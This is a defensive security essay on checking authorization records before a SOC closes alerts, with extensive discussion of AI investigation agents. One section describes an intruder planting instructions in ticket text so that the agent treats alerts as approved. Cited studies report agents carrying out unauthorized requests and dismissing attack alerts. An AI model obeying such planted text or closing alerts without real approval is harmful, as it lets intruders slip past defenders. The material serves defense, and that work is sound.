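An unanswered query doesn't confirm that the activity was authorized. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, had 229 people create accounts for what looked like a psychological test. Some later received an email about their own login, and others about a login they hadn't made. People recognized their own logins from the device and location, but only 22% of those who should have changed their password did so. Employees who hear from their own security team may respond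 better than participants with a throwaway account. Still, a SOC that closes alerts when nobody objects would be relying on people to act on a suspicious notification, which most participants didn't do.

### Bots and agents that ask the employee

Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting* (2016) describes how the company automated questions to employees about sensitive commands. When monitoring software detects such a command, a bot sends a chat message to the employee whose account ran it. After the employee acknowledges the command, the bot sends a confirmation request to their phone, because an intruder might control the chat account. If the employee denies the action or doesn't reply within a few minutes, the alert goes to the security team. Alerts for some actions go to the team whatever the employee answers, and copying a directory database should be one of those actions.

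A year later, Dropbox's *Meet Securitybot* presented a version that other companies could use freely. It also asks the employee for a brief explanation and verifies the reply with a second login factor (proof of identity beyond the password). If the employee answers "no", the bot alerts the security team immediately. Other replies appear beside the alerts in hourly or daily summaries, so a person can still notice an explanation that doesn't fit. At Slack, by contrast, there was usually no further review once the employee confirmed the activity.

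Dropbox let the bot "snooze" after most alerts to avoid annoying people. After an engineer confirmed one use of sudo, a command that runs a program with administrator rights, the bot didn't ask about further uses for a while. That is sensible for sudo, but an intruder who shares the engineer's account during the snooze can act without the engineer being asked about it. A SOC should therefore ask about every high-impact action. Neither company reported how often employees confirmed actions they hadn't taken.

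Elastic adopted the idea for actions that are common but dangerous when an intruder performs them, such as registering a new device as a second login factor. The employee receives a chat message with two buttons. Clicking "yes" closes the case as having no impact, and clicking "no" opens a chat channel with the incident response team. Elastic's description doesn't mention requiring a second factor to answer. Requiring one might not help with a new-device alert unless it has to come from a device the employee registered earlier, because an intruder could use the new device to confirm its registration.

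Some newer investigation agents conduct the conversation themselves. In Dropzone AI's *AI Interviewer Eliminates SOC Investigation Delays*, an agent contacts the user through Slack, follows up on vague or inconsistent answers, and adds the transcript to its report. Administrators choose which investigations may include an interview and whether a person must approve it first. The vendor says investigations typically finish in 3 to 10 minutes, including the interview, but it doesn't describe a separate channel or a new login for the person answering. Exaforce's *Agentic AI SOC platform* messages managers as well as users, which is more useful for authorization if the manager is entitled to approve the action.

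Other agents investigate without asking people, or leave the question to an analyst. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a service, first prototyped in May 2025, in which one agent directs questions to four expert agents, all of them language models. No step involves asking the employee, although a later instalment on collaboration with people is planned. In Elastic's 2026 system, the agent's report includes a line about what to check or whom to ask, and an analyst then decides whether to close the case.

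### A channel the intruder does not control

An answer is weak evidence, no matter who asks, if it comes through an account the intruder may control. An intruder with Keller's password may also have her email and chat, and could reply "yes, that was me, testing the backup" within seconds. A language model that interviews the intruder would get a cover story, and its follow-up questions would give the intruder chances to improve it.

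The SOC should therefore contact Keller without relying on the suspect account, for example by calling the number that the personnel department had on file before the alert. Her confirmation should also require a fresh login with a strong factor, such as a physical security key that she has to touch. A chat session that is already open shows only that someone logged in earlier, and the intruder may have stolen it.

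A confirmation request on a phone is safer than a chat reply, but an attacker can still persuade someone to approve it. Dropzone AI recounts an attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in February 2023. An employee entered a password on a fake login page. About 20 minutes later, the attacker phoned the employee, posing as IT staff, to get the second factor. Coinbase's security team noticed unusual activity and contacted the employee through internal channels, and the employee broke off contact with the attacker.

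An intruder could phone Keller in the same way and claim that pressing "Confirm" will stop a faulty alarm. The request should therefore state what she is confirming, for example that she ran ntdsutil on DC-02 at 02:14. She also needs a way to check that the request is genuine, such as calling the SOC on the number in the company directory.

Attackers also pose as employees to get the help desk to reset passwords and second factors. In 2025, the cleaning products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a damaging intrusion in August 2023. Clorox alleged that a caller had posed as an employee and that help desk staff had reset login credentials without verifying the caller's identity. Cognizant denied responsibility for the breach and said Clorox had hired it for a narrow help desk service, not to manage its security.

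A caller who obtains such resets can pass the fresh login meant to keep them out. Before trusting Keller's confirmation, the analyst should check whether her password, phone number or second factor has changed recently. If so, someone who knows her should confirm her identity in person or on a video call, ideally both, because attackers can now imitate a voice or face.

### What a "yes" settles

If Keller answers over a secure channel after a fresh login, her "yes" is good evidence that she made the snapshot, but not that anyone approved it. She may have been curious, misunderstood her instructions or decided to sell the database. The SOC also needs the head of infrastructure to confirm that someone approved it.

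| | Keller says she did it | Keller says she did not |
|---|---|---|
| The head of infrastructure approved it beforehand | Authorized, with a record written late | Somebody else used her account, so the SOC escalates |
| The head of infrastructure says nobody approved it | Contradicted, because she acted without approval | Contradicted, and probably an attack |

Keller's answer and the approver's must also cover the same work. If the person who approved the snapshot had never heard of the copy to FS-07, the copy remains unresolved even though Keller admits making it.

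*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes a case in which the account holder was the intruder. Sjouwerman's security training company, KnowBe4, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, and sent him a laptop. He was a North Korean worker using a stolen American identity.

Alerts about his account began at 9:55 pm on 15 July 2024. The SOC contacted him on Slack, according to slides by KnowBe4. He answered that he had been following a router guide to fix a slow connection and that this might have caused a compromise. The SOC asked him to discuss it on a call, but he said he was unavailable and later stopped replying. The SOC cut off his laptop at about 10:20 pm. Sjouwerman says KnowBe4 lost no data and credits the highly restricted access it gives new staff.

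The account's holder was at the keyboard, so he would have passed even a perfect identity check. His story about the router was plausible too. A better question for the SOC was whether his manager had asked him to run those programs, and the SOC was right to disconnect the laptop while waiting for a satisfactory answer.

### Emergency changes and approval afterwards

A company with an emergency procedure has already authorized on-call engineers to do what a repair requires, as long as someone reviews their actions afterwards. The reviewer has to establish that there was an emergency and that the repair required each action.

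The best evidence of an emergency predates the action and comes from a system that the engineer doesn't control. In the earlier example of the failed disk, that is the record of the page that woke Keller at 01:50. A ticket she writes at 09:30 about the same disk is only her own account of the night, but it is useful if it agrees with the paging record and the disk's error log. Backing up the data before replacing the disk would be a normal part of the repair, and copying it to FS-07 may be too, because a backup on a failing disk is of little use. The reviewer still has to check that the procedure allows her to put the directory database there.

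Break-glass access needs the same review, but it should be rare, so the SOC can react sooner. The SOC can treat every use as high-impact and phone the on-call manager to ask what the emergency is, because the justification the engineer types is not enough.

The alert stays unverified until the review is complete, even if the SOC has confirmed the emergency and restored Keller's account. A reasonable deadline for the ticket is the end of the next working day. The reviewer must be someone other than Keller and should compare the session log with her ticket, because an intruder, or Keller herself, may have done something that isn't in the ticket.

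Managers sometimes also approve ordinary work afterwards to help a colleague who forgot to open a ticket. Such an approval shows that the manager accepts the work now, but not that anyone had agreed to it by 02:14. A manager who has heard only Keller's explanation knows only what she told him. If he did agree beforehand, he can say when and how, and the SOC can record that. If he didn't, the SOC should record the work as unapproved even when it turns out to be harmless. Otherwise, staff will learn that they can put off opening a ticket until someone asks for it.

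### How many alerts remain

The hypothetical SOC discussed earlier had 2,985 benign alerts and 49.5 attacks without a record. Suppose owners can confirm an earlier approval for 80% of the benign alerts within a day. That settles 2,388 and leaves 597 for the analysts, or about 12 for each attack instead of 60. At half an hour per alert, the analysts' work on benign alerts falls from about 1,490 hours to 300. The owners spend about 250 hours answering questions, at five minutes each.

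UnderDefense (2026), a security vendor, claims in its marketing that asking the person involved is the fastest way to resolve 80% of alerts about unusual behavior. The 80% is an assumption, and the claim concerns the person who acted, who usually can't approve the action.

The saving is also real only if owners check before they answer. If they still answered 80% of the questions but always said yes, they would confirm about 40 of the 49.5 attacks as authorized. The SOC would close as many attacks as if it had accepted any plausible story, and it would have an approval on file for each one. To detect this habit, a SOC can occasionally ask an owner about an action that never happened.

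Approving recurring jobs in advance reduces the number of questions owners have to answer. Suppose such jobs cause 60% of the benign alerts without a record, or 1,791 alerts. If the 10,000 alerts cover a month, about 60 nightly jobs would produce that many, and approving each job once could replace all of those questions. Owners would have 1,194 benign alerts left to answer. If they confirmed 80% of those, the analysts would have 239 to investigate instead of 597.

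The analysts may gain less than that, because owners recognize recurring jobs most easily. If the owners would have confirmed all 1,791 alerts from recurring jobs anyway, their overall confirmation rate of 80% means they can confirm only half of the others. Approving the recurring jobs in advance would then save the owners about 150 hours, but the analysts would still have the same 597 alerts.

An approval for a recurring job should list the account, the machine, the exact version of the script, the schedule and the destination of any copy. It should also expire, so that someone occasionally asks whether the company still needs the job.

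A single activity can account for much of the queue. In the AI-related alerts examined in Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), one detection at one customer produced 55% of the "critical" verdicts. The detection flagged Expand.exe, a Windows program that unpacks files, as a sign of someone moving tools between machines. A developer's coding agent had triggered it while setting up its working environment. Intezer judged this normal for the work, but that doesn't make it authorized. The developer's manager could approve that step once, for that agent on that machine. Asking the developer each time could produce an honest but wrong "no" if they hadn't noticed the agent running Expand.exe.

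### Teams with poor paperwork

Managers may object that the rule punishes teams that keep poor records. Suppose two teams each cause 100 harmless alerts a month. One records 90% of its work and receives 10 questions, while the other records 40% and receives 60, some at night. The second team may be short of staff or handle most of the emergencies, in which case the SOC interrupts the people with the least time to answer.

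The SOC can reply that the unmatched alerts show where the gaps are. Analysts can note which of the four causes applied when they resolve each alert. If the head of infrastructure keeps approving work by phone, a shorter ticket form might help. If the company never required approval for this kind of work, it can decide whether to start. If the search missed the tickets, the team did nothing wrong and the SOC has to fix its search.

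Poor records also make intruders harder to find among that team's alerts. Under the earlier assumptions that 1 alert in 200 is an attack and that 99% of attacks have no matching record, a missing record raises the odds of an attack to about 1:20 in the careful team but only to about 1:121 in the other, where missing records are so common. An intruder would do better to steal an account from the second team, so its managers have a reason to improve the records besides satisfying the SOC.

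The response to a missing record fails if the company scores teams by their number of unmatched alerts. A team can improve its score by opening a ticket for "all servers, all weekend", which would also cover an intruder's activity. The SOC should therefore also track how many machines and hours each team's tickets cover, and help the busiest teams write their first approvals for recurring jobs.

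## Records that an attacker can write, alter or borrow

An intruder who has Keller's password can probably use her account to open tickets, edit them and read her colleagues' tickets, and so doesn't have to rely on a broad ticket that happens to cover the attack. If the SOC closes alerts based on authorization records, the intruder has a reason to supply one.

A record is evidence only to the extent that the suspected intruder could not have produced it. In the illustration with 10,000 alerts, a matching record was strong evidence because only 1% of attacks had one. At a company where administrators can approve their own tickets, that share could approach 100%.

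The investigator should therefore first list what the intruder would control if the alert were an attack. For the snapshot on DC-02, the list starts with adm-keller and probably includes Keller's everyday account, her mailbox and her workstation. A record that someone could have written using only those doesn't count. Other records count if they meet four conditions:

- The investigator read the record in the system of record, where the company officially keeps it, and not in a copy or quotation.
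- Someone other than the requester approved it, and that person was entitled to do so.
- The approval came after the last change to the required fields and before the action.
- The intruder could not have rewritten the record's history.

### A ticket number in a command line

Administrators often type a ticket number into a command or script so that colleagues can see why they ran it. An intruder can type one too, as in the cover stories that misled Canale's models. The number may even belong to a real ticket, since hundreds of employees can often read the ticket list.

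The analyst should search the ticket system directly for work on DC-02 at 02:14, using an account the SOC controls, and ignore the quoted ticket number until the search is finished. If the search finds the same ticket, the quoted number adds no further evidence. If the number belongs to a ticket about a printer, Keller may have mistyped it, but the analyst now has something specific to ask her.

An agent shouldn't follow links in the logs either. *Scattered Spider* (2023, last revised July 2025), an advisory from the FBI and its partner agencies, describes a criminal group that impersonates staff and has registered web addresses combining a victim's name with words such as "servicedesk" or "helpdesk". The group used these addresses for phishing, but an intruder could also put a link to a similar site in a command line, leading an agent to a ticket page that the intruder wrote.

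An attacker who controls a machine can make it display a convincing false record. CISA's *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software*, from January 2023, describes a fraud in which criminals persuaded people, including US federal employees, to let them connect to their computers and then to log in to their bank accounts. The criminals altered the account summary on the screen to show an excessive refund and asked the victims to pay back the difference. The bank could have told the victims that there had been no refund. A screenshot of an approved ticket from Keller's workstation deserves as little trust as that account summary.

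### Tickets from a compromised account

If Keller's account both opened and approved a ticket, the ticket shows only that someone could log in as Keller. A good ticket system refuses such approvals, but the investigator should still check that the requester and the approver are different people. Comparing account names isn't enough, because Keller has two accounts.

The approver also has to appear in the company's written rule on who may approve a copy of the directory database, and the investigator should check the history of the approver's account. According to the FBI, Scattered Spider creates new identities inside its victims' systems and sometimes supports them with fake social media profiles. An approver whose account is four days old, or who received approval rights the day before, could be one of these identities.

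An intruder can also take over the accounts of real approvers. In earlier intrusions, Scattered Spider added its own login service to the victim's single sign-on, the system that lets employees use one login for many applications, and could then log in as anyone. The agencies have not identified this as a current tactic, but an intruder who used it could have requested the snapshot as Keller and approved it as the head of infrastructure. Stealing ntds.dit can have a similar effect once the intruder recovers the passwords, so the SOC should distrust any password-only approval made after a suspected theft.

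Requiring a physical security key for each approval makes this harder. But Scattered Spider registers its own second factors on accounts it has taken over, so the investigator should check that the approver's key was not added recently.

### Changes after the approval

One of the three tickets considered earlier, CHG-4103, approved a snapshot of DC-02 but did not mention the copy to FS-07. Suppose the analyst opens it on Wednesday morning and finds both steps, with the head of infrastructure listed as approver. Its edit history explains the difference:

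| Time | Account | Event in CHG-4103 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:05 | Keller | Creates the ticket with a snapshot of DC-02 as its only step |
| Monday 15:20 | Head of infrastructure | Approves the ticket |
| Wednesday 02:40 | Keller | Adds a copy to the restore-test share on FS-07 |

Someone added the second step nine minutes after the copy, and the head of infrastructure never saw that step. The snapshot is still authorized, but the copy is unverified.

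Checking that the edit came before the action would not be enough. If someone had added the step on Tuesday, the ticket would have included the copy before it happened, under the name of an approver who had not agreed to it. The times have to fall in this order:

last change to a required field ≤ approval < action

The investigator can reconstruct the version that the approver accepted and compare the action with that version alone. Better still, the ticket system can cancel an approval whenever someone changes the engineer, target, time window or steps. All times should come from the server's clock, because engineers type fields such as "planned start" themselves.

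The people who administer the ticket system may also be able to alter its edit history. CISA recommends keeping security logs in a separate central store where no one can change an entry once it is written. A company can send a record of every ticket creation, edit and approval to the same store. If the ticket system then shows an approval that the store lacks, either someone tampered with the ticket or the copying failed, and the action stays unverified until the SOC knows which. The store needs its own administrator accounts, because otherwise an intruder who takes over the domain could change both the ticket history and the stored copy.

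### A genuine ticket as cover for other work

An intruder who can read tickets doesn't need to forge one. If CHG-4101 approves a snapshot and a copy for Wednesday between 02:00 and 04:00, the intruder can wait and use Keller's account during that window. The SOC should assume intruders know the maintenance schedule. According to the FBI, Scattered Spider searches victims' email and chat for signs that anyone has noticed the intrusion, and often joins the calls where staff discuss their response.

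Comparing every action in the session with the ticket exposes any work beyond the approved steps. The investigator should also count how many times each step was performed. CHG-4101 approves one snapshot, so if DC-02 logs two that night, the ticket can't cover both. If the log alone doesn't show which one was Keller's, both stay unverified until she answers over a channel the intruder doesn't control.

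Before an engineer closes a ticket for high-impact work, the company can have her list what she did. If the log contains a snapshot that she left out, the analyst has a reason to call her even though the ticket would cover the snapshot. The company can also hide the details of such tickets from employees not involved in the work, which makes the approved window harder to find.

### Approved remote-management tools

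Remote monitoring and management software lets IT staff control many computers from one console. A client program on each computer connects to a server that receives commands from the console. Many companies can use the same product, each with its own server or tenant (a separate area on the vendor's servers). An approved-tool list that contains only the product's name therefore also approves every other customer's copy, including an attacker's.

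In the fraud that CISA described, the criminals configured genuine copies of two such products, AnyDesk and ScreenConnect, to connect to their own server. The copies ran without installation or administrator rights, so a control that only blocked the installation of unapproved software would have missed them.

When attackers install authentic remote-access software, the useful evidence is in the client's configuration, because checking the program file only confirms that it is authentic. *Operation BlueDash Deploys Level RMM and ScreenConnect via Fake Teams Update* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a fake update that downloaded the official installer for Level, a remote management product, and enrolled the victim's computer in the attackers' account. *Fake Adobe and Zoom Updates Install ScreenConnect for Persistent Remote Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found the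 addresses of the attackers' servers inside the ScreenConnect installers from another campaign.

The check compares the server, tenant or instance that the client reports to with the company's own. The approved-tool list therefore needs an entry such as "ScreenConnect, connected to our instance", with the instance's identifier. Elastic's detection rule *Newly Observed ScreenConnect Host Server* does part of this. It raises an alert when a computer connects to a ScreenConnect server not previously observed, and it includes instructions for the analyst to confirm that the product is approved and look at the server's address. But the rule excludes connections to the vendor's official cloud, so it would miss an attacker who rents a tenant there. Comparing the full identifier would catch that attacker.

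This check is worth doing because the abuse is common. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) reports that remote monitoring and management (RMM) tools were involved in 45% of the incidents that the security company Huntress handled on customers' computers in the first quarter of 2026. Those customers are not a random sample of companies, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

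#### When the approved instance is the one under attack

On 11 November 2026, an intruder gained access to the ScreenConnect consoles of several organizations and used them to send commands to managed computers. *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) reports that the commands installed attacker-controlled copies of ScreenConnect on at least 288 computers at 48 organizations. The intruder reached about a third of them within 10 minutes and all within about 90.

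Huntress traced the activity to RMM+, an add-on from another developer that lets other programs operate ScreenConnect. The add-on bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and two-factor authentication, relying on a shared key instead. Two versions accepted an empty key if nobody had set one. Most of the installations Huntress reviewed seemed legitimate, and staff had usually added them for a project and then left them in place. ConnectWise, which makes ScreenConnect, said it had found no vulnerability in the product and was still investigating how the intruder got in.

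Comparing identifiers would have flagged the new copies, because they reported to the attacker, but not the commands that installed them, because those came through the victims' approved instances. Cybernews' *Ongoing attack* reports at least three probably hijacked instances with separate identifiers, so blocking one known bad identifier would not have stopped the others.

Each command from the approved instance therefore needs its own record, such as a technician's login and an approved job that covers that command on those computers. *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks*, published by Splashtop, which sells a competing product, says Huntress saw commands arrive with no matching login activity. Checking for a login would have exposed these commands, even though the tool's identifier made them look approved.

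The attackers' software also stopped the genuine client and prepared the rogue copy to take its place, reusing the genuine client's code so that the computer still looked normal. A company that checks the identifier only when it first installs the client would miss the replacement, so it has to repeat the check. It also has to react quickly, because if the SOC had waited 15 minutes for an owner's reply before acting, the intruder would already have reached a third of the computers.

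Suppliers create the same problem. Huntress' *Bitter Pill* describes attackers who entered healthcare organizations through a pharmacy software maker's ScreenConnect instance. A customer that had approved that instance would have found that its identifier matched the approval record. To learn whether the supplier had planned any work, the customer would have had to request the supplier's job record through a contact it already had. The attackers then installed more remote-access tools, which an instance check could have caught.

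### Compromise of the ticket system

An intruder who can write to the ticket system's database doesn't need Keller's account or the approver's. The closest recent case involves ServiceNow, whose software many organizations use for tickets and configuration data. In June 2026, the company said a flaw could let someone obtain information from customers' systems without logging in. According to SC Media's *ServiceNow says security researchers, not hackers, accessed data*, ServiceNow found unexplained activity that had begun on 2 June, and it released a fix on 5 June.

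Whether this was an attack is disputed. ServiceNow believes the activity came from security researchers or customers testing their own systems, and the researchers told the company they had kept no data. Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, said the attribution was less clear because at least one system publicly linked to the activity also seemed to have targeted other companies' cloud products with similar weaknesses.

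It is also unclear whether anyone could have changed a ticket. Techzine's *ServiceNow patches vulnerability after unauthorized access* reports speculation among administrators that the flawed interface let outsiders create or modify data, but ServiceNow had published no technical details. In July, *ServiceNow уверяет* (Antipov, 2026) reported that attackers had begun breaking into ServiceNow through a critical flaw that can be exploited without logging in, while the company maintained that it had not been hacked. Neither report establishes that an intruder altered an approval.

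No public intrusion report appears to describe a forged change ticket, but a SOC that accepted one might never discover it. Intruders have also had little need to forge tickets where analysts close alerts on plausible explanations, and they would have more reason to do so if more SOCs required records.

The June incident suggests checking which account made each approval or edit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the requests appeared in ServiceNow's logs under the "Guest" account and looked like routine activity. A SOC can reject any approval or edit from a guest account, or from an automated account that has no reason to change tickets, and raise an alert. If the SOC learns that someone has broken into the ticket system, it should stop closing alerts on the basis of tickets from that period until it has compared those tickets with the separate store.

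### Instructions inside a ticket

A ticket's description, comments and attachments can contain any text, and at many companies any employee can open a ticket. An intruder could therefore write instructions to the investigation agent in a ticket, for example to treat all alerts about DC-02 that night as approved. The agent would read them in a system it has good reason to trust.

The company should treat ticket text as data and give the agent as little of it as possible. A program outside the language model can fetch the ticket and pass on only structured fields, which hold values from a fixed set or a fixed format:

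| Field | What the program passes on |
|---|---|
| Status | One of a few fixed values, such as "approved" or "rejected" |
| Requester and approver | Employee numbers |
| Targets | Inventory numbers |
| Time window | Two server-checked times |
| Procedure | The number and version of an approved procedure |

Numbers are safer than names because an attacker may be able to choose a name. Someone who can rename a computer or set an account's display name could put a sentence in the name, and the agent would read it with the rest of the record.

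Structured fields also keep cover stories from reaching the model. If a ticket has a comment that reads "Head of infrastructure agreed by phone" but its approver field is empty, the program reports only that nobody has approved the ticket.

The action field is the hardest to check because many tickets describe the steps only in prose. A separate language model with no tools can compare the logged action with the approved version of the steps, and it is given only those two texts. It returns "covered", "not covered" or "unclear" and quotes the line it relied on. A program then checks that the quoted line appears in the approved version.

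A hidden instruction could still mislead this model into answering "covered", but the intruder would first have to get the instruction past the approver, and a wrong answer affects only one of the six fields. For the most sensitive actions, the company can avoid the risk by requiring a procedure number instead of prose.

### Two-person approval

Most of these checks depend on a second person. Under two-person approval, one person requests an action and another, who is entitled to approve it, has to agree before it goes ahead. An intruder who has stolen the requester's account then has to steal an approver's account too, or persuade the approver to agree. Asking is risky because the intruder has to describe the action before carrying it out, and the approver may call Keller about it.

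The protection disappears if the approver doesn't read the requests. Suppose all 50 intruders in the illustration use their stolen accounts to request approval before they act, and every approved request produces a matching record. As before, 70% of benign alerts have a matching record.

| Intruders' requests that the approver accepts | Attacks closed | Likelihood ratio of a matching record |
|---|---|---|
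| 2% | 1 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 45 | 1.29 |

If the approver is careless, as in the last row, the SOC dismisses more attacks than the 40 it would have dismissed by accepting plausible stories. Activity with a matching record is then slightly more likely to be an attack than activity without one, because intruders complete the paperwork more reliably than staff do.

Adding a second approver helps less than it seems to, because the second may assume that the first has checked. If each accepts 20% of intruders' requests and they judge independently, 4% get through. If the second instead accepts 90% of what the first has accepted, 18% get through, and the company has doubled the work to reduce the share from 20% to 18%.

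There is little published evidence on how often people approve changes without reading them. The nearest documented case involves login prompts. According to an FBI advisory, Scattered Spider has repeatedly sent employees prompts for logins they had not started, until they pressed "Accept". The advisory doesn't give a success rate, and a manager reading a change request is under less pressure than someone receiving repeated prompts.

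A company can measure how often its staff approve requests without reading them. It can start with approval times, because a manager who accepts a two-page plan four seconds after it arrives has not read it. It can also occasionally submit a test request that any careful reader would refuse, such as one to copy the directory database to a laptop, and cancel it before anyone can act on it.

Approvers read more carefully when they have fewer requests and each one is clear. A request labeled "Copy every password hash in the company to FS-07" gets more attention than one labeled "Maintenance on DC-02". Approvers should see the machine, the data and the destination before approving, and should have time to ask a question without delaying a repair.

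### Attacks that no record check can catch

Some attacks match a valid record in every field. An intruder who controls Keller's workstation could carry out CHG-4101 in her place, within the approved window and with the approved destination. Every check would pass until Keller went to do the work and found it already done. An intruder could also trick Keller into requesting the work, and the head of infrastructure into approving it, for a restore test that nobody needs.

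An insider with real approval rights is even harder to catch. If the head of infrastructure wants to sell the directory database, he can approve a snapshot and have Keller make it. The snapshot is then authorized, even though it lets him steal the company's passwords.

The company can respond by requiring approval from two people in different departments for the few actions that would endanger every account, so that the head of infrastructure can no longer approve them alone. Two insiders working together would still get past this check, as would anyone who controls both the ticket system and the separate store.

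The SOC may still catch these attackers later, because stealing the database usually takes more than the approved steps. CHG-4101 covers only a copy to the restore-test share. Sending the file from FS-07 to an address outside the company needs a separate approval.

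## Making an investigation agent require authorization before it closes an alert

An investigation agent can do much of this checking. It can find out which machine held an address at 02:09, search for tickets under a server's old name and draft the question to the head of infrastructure. But it may still close the alert without finding an approval. A SOC can prevent this by letting the agent propose closing an alert but not close it. An ordinary program then retrieves the authorization record, compares it with the logs and decides whether to close the alert.

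### The closure rule

The closure rule is the condition that must hold before an alert closes, and a program outside the language model enforces it. For dual-use activity, the condition is that approved records cover every action in the session. The steps are:

1. The program lists the actions in the session from the logs.
2. The agent investigates and proposes a verdict. To propose closure, it has to give the number of a record for each action and the fields it relies on.
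3. The program retrieves each record again from the system where the company officially keeps it. It also searches for refusals and other records that conflict with the action.
4. The program compares the approved version of each record with the action.
5. The program closes the alert if every action has a match. Otherwise the alert stays open as unverified, or goes to an analyst at once if a record conflicts.

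Only the program's account has permission to close alerts. The agent can escalate whenever it finds a reason, because a needless escalation wastes an analyst's time but doesn't cause an attack to be missed.

The program lists the actions because an agent could leave out the copy to FS-07 and still match every action it listed. The program also retrieves the ticket again, because the agent may have misread it or copied its number from a command line that the intruder wrote.

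```
decide(alert, proposal):
    try:
        actions = actions_from_logs(alert)
        if actions is empty: return UNVERIFIED

        outcome = AUTHORIZED
        for each action in actions:
            if conflicting_record_exists(action): return CONTRADICTED
            record = fetch_approved_version(proposal.record_for(action))
            if record is missing
               or not valid_approval(record, action)
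               or not covers_required_fields(record, action):
                outcome = UNVERIFIED
        return outcome
    on any error: return UNVERIFIED

outcome = decide(alert, proposal)
if proposal.verdict is ESCALATE or outcome is CONTRADICTED:
    escalate(alert)
else if proposal.verdict is CLOSE and outcome is AUTHORIZED:
    close(alert)
else:
    ask_owner_and_hold(alert)
```

`valid_approval` applies the earlier tests of who approved the record and when, and `covers_required_fields` compares the fields. Ordinary code can do both, except that steps written in prose need the separate language model described earlier, which has no tools.

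Two lines guard against errors. "Every action has a record" is trivially true of an empty list, so without the check for one, a failed log search would close the alert. The error handler keeps the alert from closing when a lookup fails, for example because the ticket system is down. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) recommends the same behavior for agents' actions in general, blocking them by default when the program that checks the policy fails. It also reports from field tests that strict enforcement causes friction, because an agent can become too constrained to be useful. In a SOC, unverified alerts would pile up whenever the ticket system fails, so someone should be told about the outage before the owners start getting calls.

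### One run

Suppose the agent investigates Keller's alert and finds CHG-4103, a ticket that approves a snapshot of DC-02 but does not mention a copy. The agent proposes closing the alert and cites the ticket for both the snapshot and the copy, explaining that a restore test needs the database on another server.

| Action in the log | Record cited by the agent | Result of the program's comparison | Outcome |
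|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at 02:14 | CHG-4103 | Engineer, server, time and step match | Authorized |
| Copy to FS-07 at 02:31 | CHG-4103 | No approved step covers a copy | Unverified |

The program keeps the alert open and sends the head of infrastructure a question about the copy. It also suspends adm-keller and starts the 15-minute deadline, following the SOC's procedure for directory databases. The agent's explanation was sensible, and a SOC that closed alerts on plausibility would have accepted it. If the ticket had been CHG-4101, which approves both steps, the program would have closed the alert without involving an analyst.

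An agent needs a category for alerts like this one, and some designs put them in the wrong one. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that escalates an alert if any of its separate checks calls for it. But the team files alerts with insufficient evidence as "undetermined", a subcategory of "non-actionable" alongside expected behavior and faulty detection rules. The alert about Keller's unverified copy could leave the queue that way. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) keeps "uncertain" separate from "benign" and has another outcome for alerts that need more data, which makes the agent search once more.

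### Why an instruction or a confidence score is weaker

A SOC could instruct the agent to close an alert only after finding a matching approval, instead of using a program to enforce this rule. The model would then have to interpret the instruction each time, alongside text that an attacker may have written.

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) compares such instructions with stronger controls, for agents that operate physical devices such as locks. A request is legitimate only if it meets seven conditions. Agents whose instructions included all seven still carried out 25% of unauthorized requests on average, ranging from 7% to 88% depending on the model. A second language model that only checked the conditions reduced the average to 18%. But two of the six models tested in that role let through more than 40% of unauthorized requests, and another refused 40% of legitimate ones.

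In most of the failures, a model accepted a value that resembled the required one. A SOC agent would make the same mistake if it took a ticket for DC-01 as approval for work on DC-02. A program that compared exact values rejected all 5,550 unauthorized requests and admitted all 3,960 authorized ones. Every condition in the test had an exact value to compare, so a SOC shouldn't expect a perfect score on tickets written in prose.

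*NOMOS* (2026) found a smaller gap on a set of airline tasks. Agents completed about as many tasks when a second language model checked their actions against the written policy as when a program did. The program was clearly better only when the checking model ran on local hardware. In that comparison, agents succeeded in all five attempts at 32% of the tasks with the program and 16% with the model. Checking with the hosted model also took 347 model calls that the program didn't need.

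A good enough model can therefore match a program on ordinary work. The better reasons to use a program are that an attacker can't change its decision by argument and that anyone can reproduce that decision. *SOCpilot* (2026), a system for incident response, uses a rule engine instead of a second language model so that its decisions can be reproduced. The engine lists each violated rule, and its decisions don't change when a provider updates a model. The system in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) similarly fixes an alert's severity and the response plan before the model runs, and treats the model's text as advice.

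A confidence threshold could let an agent close alerts without reading them, and a better model won't solve this. In the illustration with 10,000 alerts, 99.5% are harmless, so a perfectly calibrated model could call any of them benign with 99.5% confidence before reading it. A 90% threshold would close them all. An authorization record lowers the odds of an attack to 1:13,930. To match that, the model would need to be 99.993% confident, and that confidence would have to be accurate.

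Actual models are far from this. Gemini 4's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.18 in Canale's experiment, only moderately better than flash-lite's 0.25. The training examples for Canale's small models all had a confidence of 0.9, so the models output 0.9 in every answer, and a rule that required at least 0.9 never stopped any of them.

### What agents do when a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues studied how agents come to dismiss attacks. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded logs from a four-day attack scenario through Wazuh, software that collects logs and raises alerts. An agent receives one alert and decides what else to look up. It can retrieve related alerts, follow a user or address through the logs, count events and look for unusual patterns. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert.

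The researchers gave the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, to agents built in five common ways:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers.
- ReAct uses each result to choose its next search, up to five times.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine reviews its own verdict and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes questions to test its verdict, answers them and decides again.

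Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five, did best but still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text and dismissed 70.2%. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may well do better.

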